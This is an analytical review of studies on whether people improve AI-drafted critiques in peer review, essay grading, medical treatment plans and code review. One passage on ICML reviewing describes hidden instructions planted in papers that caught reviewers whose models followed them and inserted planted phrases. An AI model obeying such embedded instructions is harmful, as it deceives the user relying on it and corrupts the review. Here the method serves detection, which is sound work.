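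Thakkar and colleagues used Claude to compare the old and new versions of each review. They estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions, which is two thirds of those made to reviewers who revised and about 18% of all suggestions.

Reviewers responded to these suggestions in very different ways. One had objected that three theorems relied on a strong assumption. Prompted by the model to explain why this was a problem, the reviewer added a discussion of two earlier papers that went beyond that assumption. Another had complained that a paper on image classification neglected other visual tasks, and copied the model's two suggested questions for the authors into the review word for word. A third had asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's language model. Told by the model that the paper gave results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked for Llama 3 results instead.

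To test whether the revisions were improvements, Thakkar and colleagues selected 100 reviews whose reviewers had received three or four suggestions and taken up more than 60% of them. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the organisers' summary by Zou and Thakkar on the conference blog, reports that the feedback improved quality in 89% of cases, without mentioning how the reviews were selected.

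The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the model's advice from the effect of taking a second look. Some reviewers in the control group revised their reviews too, and nobody compared their old and new versions. Length may also have influenced the judges. Reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that people who evaluate reviews are highly susceptible to length bias.

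Selecting a review for feedback made authors' replies to the reviewers 6% longer. It had no significant effect on acceptance, with 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review accepted, compared with 30.8% of papers with none.

The trial had no model-alone condition. This system couldn't have provided one, since it commented only on reviews that people had already written.

### How reviewers experienced the feedback

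Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of the ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine of them. In the survey, 78.4% said they had considered revising their reviews and 56.9% said they had revised them, about twice the revision rate in the trial. People who engaged with the feedback were therefore probably more likely to volunteer for the study.

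Even this group was lukewarm about the feedback, rating its relevance slightly above the midpoint of a seven-point scale (4.5) and its constructiveness close to the midpoint (3.9). Several interviewees called the comments generic. One, who had told authors to add an experiment and explained why, got a suggestion from the model to also ask them why they hadn't done it. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise.

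Timing was part of the problem. In the person-first order, reviewers get the advice after they have finished writing, when they are least willing to do more work. One interviewee said he wouldn't go back and revise at that point.

Interviewees also wanted help assessing a paper's novelty and rigour, which they saw as the hard part of reviewing. The tool mostly commented on how they had expressed their judgements. One interviewee wanted a model to search the literature and show whether a paper's ideas were recycled. That would help reviewers find flaws, but if they saw the results before reviewing the paper, it could also influence which flaws they looked for.

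### A model that drafts comments on essays

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested the model-first order in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For each of two essays, students submitted a draft and then a revision. Each assistant used a tool called FeedbackWriter for one essay and worked without AI for the other. The researchers randomised which assistants had the tool first, and all of an assistant's students were in the same group.

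FeedbackWriter showed the student's essay beside a list of the instructors' criteria, such as explaining that both consumers and producers bear the burden of a tax. For each criterion, GPT-4o had highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the criterion and drafted a comment. If a student had discussed only consumers, the draft might read, "Who is bearing the burden of the tax?" A comment that instructors had used in earlier semesters appeared next to the draft.

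The box for the final comment was empty by default, so an assistant who did nothing sent the student no comments, as in the 2022 study of summaries. Assistants could insert either suggestion with a click and edit it, or write their own comment. The model's verdicts on the criteria, however, were already filled in and stayed unless the assistant changed them.

Teaching assistants sent 6,121 comments on 703 essays. About 51% started as the model's drafts and 22% as the instructors' old comments. The assistants edited 806 comments after inserting them, often to add a hint or cut material that students might skip. They also overturned 11.3% of the model's verdicts.

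This shows that assistants were checking the verdicts, but not how well. GPT-4o's verdicts on 60 of the course's essays differed from an expert's 15.4% of the time. If the expert was right and the same error rate held for all the essays, assistants left at least 4% of the verdicts wrong, about a quarter of the model's mistakes. The share would be higher if they overturned any correct verdicts.

Assistants overturned four or five verdicts per essay on the first assignment, but fewer than one on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer criteria, which would have made the model more accurate. The assistants are unlikely to have grown complacent, because a different group had the tool for each assignment, but the second group may have checked less carefully from the start. Comparing the expert's verdicts with the model's for each assignment would help to show which explanation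 is right, but the published accuracy figures combine both assignments.

### Whether the students' essays improved

With FeedbackWriter, assistants sent 10.5 comments per first draft on the first assignment, compared with 6.6 without it, and 15.1 compared with 7.5 on the second. They took about as long either way. In an automated check, GPT-4.1 rated 97.6% of their feedback points accurate with FeedbackWriter and 96.0% without AI, so the extra comments don't seem to have raised the rate of false claims.

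Students' scores rose from 47% to 69% between draft and revision when their teaching assistants used FeedbackWriter, and from 50% to 67% when they didn't. After adjusting for the quality of the first draft and other factors, Lu and colleagues estimate the benefit at about 5 percentage points. They call this half a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. But scores on the revised essays had a standard deviation of 17 points, so 5 points is only about 0.3 standard deviations.

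The same GPT-4o process generated both the feedback and the scores. If the model wrongly marks an essay as failing a criterion and the assistant passes its comment on, the student may rewrite a good passage until the model marks the criterion as met, which raises the score without improving the essay. Lu and colleagues chose automated scoring partly because the assistants' own marks were inconsistent. Their check against the expert shows that the model is reasonably accurate overall, but not that it is equally accurate for essays revised with its own advice. Blind human marking of a sample of revisions from each condition would address this.

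Some of the benefit may also have come from the layout. FeedbackWriter gave each criterion its own box beside the essay, while assistants working without AI had to consult a separate spreadsheet. One assistant reported being less likely to miss a criterion with all of them in view, so a checklist without a model might have achieved part of the same gain.

Students also took a test on the material after handing in their revisions. They averaged 59% with FeedbackWriter and 56% without it, and the difference was not significant. The main statistical analysis also found no effect, but it held revision quality constant, so it would have missed any learning that came from revising better.

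The trial compared the team with people alone but not with the model alone, a comparison Lu and colleagues recommend for future work. They suggest the team would do better than the model, citing the verdicts that teaching assistants overturned and the comments they edited. This evidence shows that the assistants changed the model's output, but not that the changes helped students.

### Grading before seeing the draft

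In a trial reported in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026), eleven teaching assistants on a machine learning course first graded each answer alone. For a random half of the answers, they then saw feedback drafted by OpenAI's o4-mini, which they could use, edit or ignore. The course's instructors had asked that the teaching assistants grade first, to reduce over-reliance on the model.

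Written feedback was optional, and the drafts raised the share of answers that received it by 10.8 percentage points, from roughly 22% to 32%. When a draft was available, assistants used it in 54% of the feedback they gave, though this fell to 34% by the last assignment. The drafts added about 11 seconds per answer on average, partly because assistants gave feedback more often.

Assistants had already graded the answer before reading the draft, so the researchers could ask whether it changed their minds. In 3.9% of cases, assistants said they would lower the grade. Several told interviewers that drafts had caught errors they had missed. Asking after grading is a useful way to measure what a model adds to a person's independent search for errors, although nobody checked whether the lower grades would have been right.

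Three course experts compared 105 pairs of feedback on answers with the same score, without knowing which had involved a draft. They preferred the assisted feedback in 61.9% of pairs and the unassisted feedback in 3.8%, and had no preference in the rest. Most preferences were mild, and the main reason for them was specificity. The experts reported no hallucinated claims in either group. Students, however, rated both kinds of feedback equally useful.

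This trial also lacked a model-alone condition. According to Mahinpei and colleagues, a 2024 study by Pahi and colleagues compared all three conditions and found that feedback from teaching assistants working with AI outperformed both human-only and AI-only feedback. If so, that would be synergy, in a setting where the feedback's teaching value matters as well as its accuracy.

### Randomising permission

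Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied two rules for reviewers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conservative rule banned language models. The permissive rule allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to ask for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, points to raise or questions for the authors.

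The researchers randomised the rules by paper and by reviewer. Of 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either rule, they switched 1,686 to the conservative one. Separately, among reviewers who would work under either rule and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one, they assigned 1,008 to the conservative rule and 912 to the permissive rule. For 940 papers, at least one reviewer from each group wrote a review, so the researchers could compare the two rules on the same paper.

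| Permissive rule minus conservative rule | Randomised papers | Randomised reviewers, same paper |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's score (1 to 6) | +0.01 | +0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | −0.02 | +0.004 |
| Length of review (characters) | +250 | +199 |
| Quality as rated by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | +0.08 | −0.007 |
| Share of papers accepted | −0.5 points | |

Only the differences in length and the +0.08 difference in quality were clearly larger than chance would produce. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of each paper, may have preferred longer reviews. Adjusting for length halved the difference in quality, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which padding reviews with useless text raised the reviews' ratings.

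The comparison between the randomised papers is also slightly diluted, because papers under the permissive rule could have some reviewers who were subject to the ban, as all reviewers of papers under the conservative rule were.

### Why permission is not use

It would be a mistake to conclude that using a model makes no difference to reviews. Many reviewers used one despite the ban, and some who had permission didn't. The effect of permission is therefore smaller than the effect of use. If permission affects reviews only by changing who uses a model, then

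effect of use = effect of permission / difference in the share of reviewers using a model

This gives the average effect on reviewers who use a model only when the rules allow it. To calculate it, we need to know how many people used a model under each rule, but the available measures give different numbers.

| Sign of model use | Conservative rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who said they used a model (anonymous survey) | 22.5% | 91.5% |
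| Reviews not classed as human-written by Pangram, an AI-text detector | 51.8% | 64.6% |
| Reviews containing phrases planted by hidden instructions in the paper | about 1.5% | about 2.9% |

The hidden instructions caught only reviewers who gave the whole file to a model that followed them. The survey covered volunteers, many of whom had chosen their rule, and excluded people the organisers had caught breaking it. The detector was run on the randomised reviewers' reviews, but it can mistake polished human writing for a model's and can't detect someone who used a model only to understand the paper.

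For paper scores, the 95% interval for the effect of permission runs from −0.067 to 0.071 points. If permission raised use by 69 percentage points, as the survey suggests, the effect of use would be between about −0.1 and 0.1 points, which is negligible. If it raised use by only 13 percentage points, as the detector suggests, the effect could be between about −0.5 and 0.6 points, enough to matter for a borderline paper.

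Reviewers who used a model only to understand a paper or polish a review were not working with it as a critic. In the survey, 14.8% of reviewers under the permissive rule said they had used a model to identify strengths or weaknesses, which the rule prohibited, and 40.7% reported using one to check technical correctness, which the rule didn't mention. Some may have done both. The trial had no model-alone condition, no clean person-alone condition, and an unknown number of reviewers who worked with a model as a critic.

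Of the reviewers who used a model and answered the question, 76% said it improved their reviews. The area chairs' ratings of the randomised reviewers showed no such improvement. However, these ratings don't measure whether criticisms were correct, so a model could help reviewers find more real errors without changing either the ratings or the average score.

Planting flaws in papers would test this directly, but the trial would have to be large. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at another machine learning conference in which one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. At that rate, researchers would need nearly 2,000 reviews in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of the detection rate. ICML's main track had about 90,000 reviews in 2026, so the main obstacle would be finding enough authors willing to submit papers with deliberate errors.

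## What a person adds once the model is the stronger critic

Few experiments on critiques have tested the model alone, so the broadest evidence on whether people improve on a stronger partner comes from other tasks. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

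The table gives the second comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A negative value means the team did worse than its better member.

| Experiments | Team against its better member (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, 2020 to 2023 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
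| Making decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Generative AI only, 2026 update | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The result depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is stronger. In one of the experiments, which involved identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and teams 69%. When the same researchers used photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and teams 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. The break-even condition would produce some of this pattern by itself, since a stronger model leaves people fewer errors to correct. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because the better member is whichever scored higher in that experiment, and a high score is partly luck.

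Critiquing could count as either creating content or making decisions. The review counts any open-ended response as creating content, which would include writing a critique, but editing a pre-filled critique mostly means deciding which comments to keep. The gain for creating content rests on 34 results and is not clearly different from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each factor separately, so the gain may partly reflect experiments in which people were stronger than the model.

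Newer AI has not removed the losses. Recchia and colleagues point out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect, which might have meant that teams were catching up. The update that Vaccaro and colleagues published in October 2026 covers only generative AI, and its average loss is at least as large as the earlier one. Removing eight outliers from its 54 experiments reduces the loss to 0.20. The update doesn't clearly repeat the earlier gain for teams in which the person was stronger, since teams beat people alone by a wide margin only where the AI was stronger. Teams did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

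### Doctors who left out good advice

A randomised study by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), *First, do NOHARM*, shows one way people lose the benefit of working with a strong model. In the study, 101 generalist doctors wrote treatment plans for cases of the kind a family doctor would refer to a specialist. Each doctor had six cases: two in which they could use ordinary references but no AI, two in which they could chat with GPT-5.4, and two in which they could use any tool they liked. They wrote plans rather than critiques, but they also had to decide which of the model's points to keep.

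Specialists rated thousands of possible actions as appropriate or inappropriate. An automated grader used these ratings to score each plan on combined precision and recall, giving serious errors more weight. Doctors with access to AI scored higher than doctors without it, but lower than leading models working alone. In cases where these doctors used the chat, they sent an average of only 1.8 messages and left out many appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested.

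The researchers also calculated that if the doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors' plans and the model's advice. The combined plans are an example of the unfiltered pool described earlier. The pool probably does well here because more than 80% of the severe errors that AI systems made on these cases were omissions, so adding good advice mattered more than removing bad advice.

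This doesn't show that doctors would improve on the model at its best, because the comparison used the advice GPT-5.4 gave in those short chats, not a plan it wrote from full instructions. But the scoring may undervalue doctors. Eight language models generated the list of possible actions, so a doctor's sound idea that was missing from that list would probably earn no credit.

### A second model as the partner

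If people add little to a strong critic, a second model might do as well for much less money. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors and language models, argues that a second reader improves safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the first for the same reasons.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make errors on the same cases, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Song cites a finding from one leaderboard that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Shi and colleagues found less overlap between people's errors and a model's than between two models' errors.

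Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, measured the overlap in written critiques. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, with their original human reviews, and had three AI reviewers, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, review the same manuscripts. The researchers split all the reviews into single criticisms, and 45 scientists rated whether each was correct, significant and well supported.

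The researchers then compared each criticism with every criticism in the other reviews of the same paper. Two criticisms matched if they were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. GPT-5.4 judged most of the pairs, and the researchers corrected the results for its error rate. The share of matching pairs was 20.9% for two AI reviewers, 3.4% for two people, and 5.1% for a person and an AI reviewer. The last figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 9.0%.

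The contrast between 20.9% and 3.4% is somewhat exaggerated, because the share of matching pairs depends on the length of the reviews. If two reviews each make four criticisms and share half of them, two of the 16 possible pairs match, or 12.5%. If they each make eight and share half, four of the 64 pairs match, or 6.3%. People's reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms, while the AI reviews, which the researchers capped at five, averaged 4.2. This difference in length could explain a twofold gap between the percentages, but the actual gap is sixfold.

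Combining reviews adds less when the reviews are similar. One AI reviewer covered about 27% of a person's criticisms, and another person covered 26%. Three AI reviewers together covered 46%, but would have covered about 61% if their misses had been independent.

Scientists gave full marks on all three questions to 36% of the criticisms by the lowest-rated person on each paper and 48% of those by the top-rated person. At the midpoint of these rates, a person's review contains 3.7 such criticisms. A single AI reviewer covers about 36% of them, so the person would add a little over two good criticisms to an AI review. A second AI review contains between 2.1 and 2.5 good criticisms, but some of those will repeat the first. By this rough estimate, a person seems to add more good criticisms than a second AI, but also more weak ones, about five compared with about two.

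The estimate depends on the cap of five criticisms. When Kim and colleagues let a reviewer built on GPT-5.4 write up to 15, it wrote 7.4 on average, and its coverage of people's best criticisms rose from 27% to 42%. A second model allowed to write more might close the gap.

Adding models can also greatly increase recall. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no new errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

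But the systems also produced more than 3,600 comments, or over 360 per paper before removing duplicates. Litvak didn't measure how many were false. The original papers also had flaws, so many comments unrelated to the planted errors may be right. Nobody could read that many comments carefully for every paper, so someone or something would have to filter them. Using several models therefore reduces the need for a person to search for errors, but may increase the need for a person to check the models' comments.

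The second model also has to be good. In Song's experiment, a lightweight model from another developer reviewed the work no better than the model that had written it. When Wu and colleagues tested models on revising treatment plans, the gain was 2.6 percentage points larger when a different model revised the plan than when a model revised its own, but the strength of the model that produced the final version mattered more.

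### What each side leaves out

A partner is most useful if it finds the kinds of flaws the critic tends to miss. Nguyen and colleagues compared three AI review systems with the official reviews of 70 machine learning papers. On average, 7.2 paragraphs per paper received comments from both people and the AI systems, 9.0 from people alone and 14.7 from the AI systems alone. People wrote 39% of the comments but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, including its novelty. A typical complaint was that a paper merely combined two existing models. The AI systems wrote 68% of the comments about experiments.

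This difference may come partly from how the systems work. The best of them, OpenAIReview, checks a paper one passage at a time for a list of problems, such as errors in formulas and overstated claims. It also writes an overall assessment, but Nguyen and colleagues set that aside to focus on comments about particular passages. A model with different instructions and access to earlier papers might produce many more comments about novelty.

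Models also seem to have trouble detecting omissions. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system caught were omissions. Litvak had deleted the preregistration details (a public record of a study's plan, made before the study begins) from one paper, along with a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. No system flagged either deletion. Litvak believes a careful reviewer would have, but no people reviewed the altered papers, so the test doesn't show that a person would have caught any of the seven.

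The reviews of coding agents' instruction files, mentioned earlier, show a similar difference. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* reports that completeness and factual correctness made up 24.6% of people's concerns, but only 5.4% of AI reviewers' concerns. When three coding agents reviewed the same changes, they raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns people had raised.

Those low rates may exaggerate how much the agents miss. About 69% of the changes in the wider collection included other files, usually code, and an agent reviewing the whole change may have commented on those instead. The researchers had also turned off web access, which an agent might need to check whether a rule was out of date. And they didn't measure how often a second person would have raised the same concerns. Even the reviewers of the *Nature*-family papers raised only about a quarter of each other's criticisms.

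An AI reviewer can also report that something is missing when the paper contains it. In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists complained of this 37 times. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, reported that a paper on air pollution in China hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the paper describes the correction, with an equation. A person who finds the relevant passage can delete such a comment.

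The most common complaint, made 54 times, was that an AI reviewer didn't know what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing everything that outsiders would need to reproduce the result. The scientist who rated this comment said that the laboratory keeps that material internally and nobody expects the authors to release it. A reviewer from another field would probably not have known that, so deleting comments like this one takes specialist knowledge as well as careful reading.

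About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in any person's review. Scientists rated 82% of these correct, though they less often considered them highly significant. Some came from reading the code submitted with a paper. In one case, GPT-5.2 used the code to show that the paper's description of its central method was ambiguous. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed, and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long.

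Reviewers at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, had a similar impression of what each side misses. The organisers added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49.4% of committee members who answered a survey agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a person would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed. 46.6% agreed that it had found problems a person would have had difficulty catching, and 21.3% disagreed. These are opinions from volunteers who knew which review was the AI's. Reviewers who had just written their own review would also easily notice that the AI had left out their points, whether or not those points were right.

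### Will the person's contribution last?

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that the person's share of code review will keep shrinking. A person usually reads only the changed lines, while an agent can read the whole file, its tests, its history and the project's documentation, then write a fix and test it. An agent also doesn't get tired. These advantages let an agent examine more, but that doesn't guarantee better judgement about what matters.

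The results from Vaccaro and colleagues and from the doctors are better evidence for this view, because they measure final performance and show that people mostly failed to improve on a stronger partner. Some of what AI reviewers now miss may also be easy to fix. When allowed to write more, GPT-5.4 found more of what people had found, and a developer can add novelty or missing disclosures to the list of things a model checks.

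The opposing view is that people remain useful even when they are weaker overall, because they make different mistakes. The overlap figures support this, as does a study of more than 40,000 medical diagnoses described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only one kind, and adding a single model to a group of people, or a single person to a group of models, helped noticeably. The researchers attribute this to people and models making systematically different errors, which cancel out. But critiques can't be combined by something like a vote, as diagnoses can, because when one reviewer out of five reports a flaw, the other four may have missed it.

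People also contribute some knowledge that no model has seen. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* classifies 4% to 6% of people's review comments as passing on knowledge, such as by naming an existing file for the developer to follow. Between 17% and 31% were questions or other comments aimed at understanding the code. A model won't learn about an unwritten convention or what a customer asked for last week through better reasoning alone. A company could write more of this knowledge down, but it would first have to know what the model lacked.

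The two views are compatible. A model critic can improve until it misses few flaws, while people remain better than another model at finding those few. The person's work would then be worth paying for only where a missed flaw would have serious consequences.

Another problem with using the overlap studies to defend teams is that people wrote their reviews without seeing the model's list, so the results support combining separate reviews more than editing a pre-filled critique. People may lose their different perspective once they see it. Developers who started from GPT-4's review found far fewer of the issues it had missed than their unassisted colleagues' performance would suggest.

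None of these studies compared how much a person's separate review, the same person's edits, and a second strong model's review would each add to one strong model's list of criticisms. Researchers could compare a separate human review with a second AI review using the criticisms that Kim and colleagues collected, which already have expert ratings. Testing the edits would require a new experiment.
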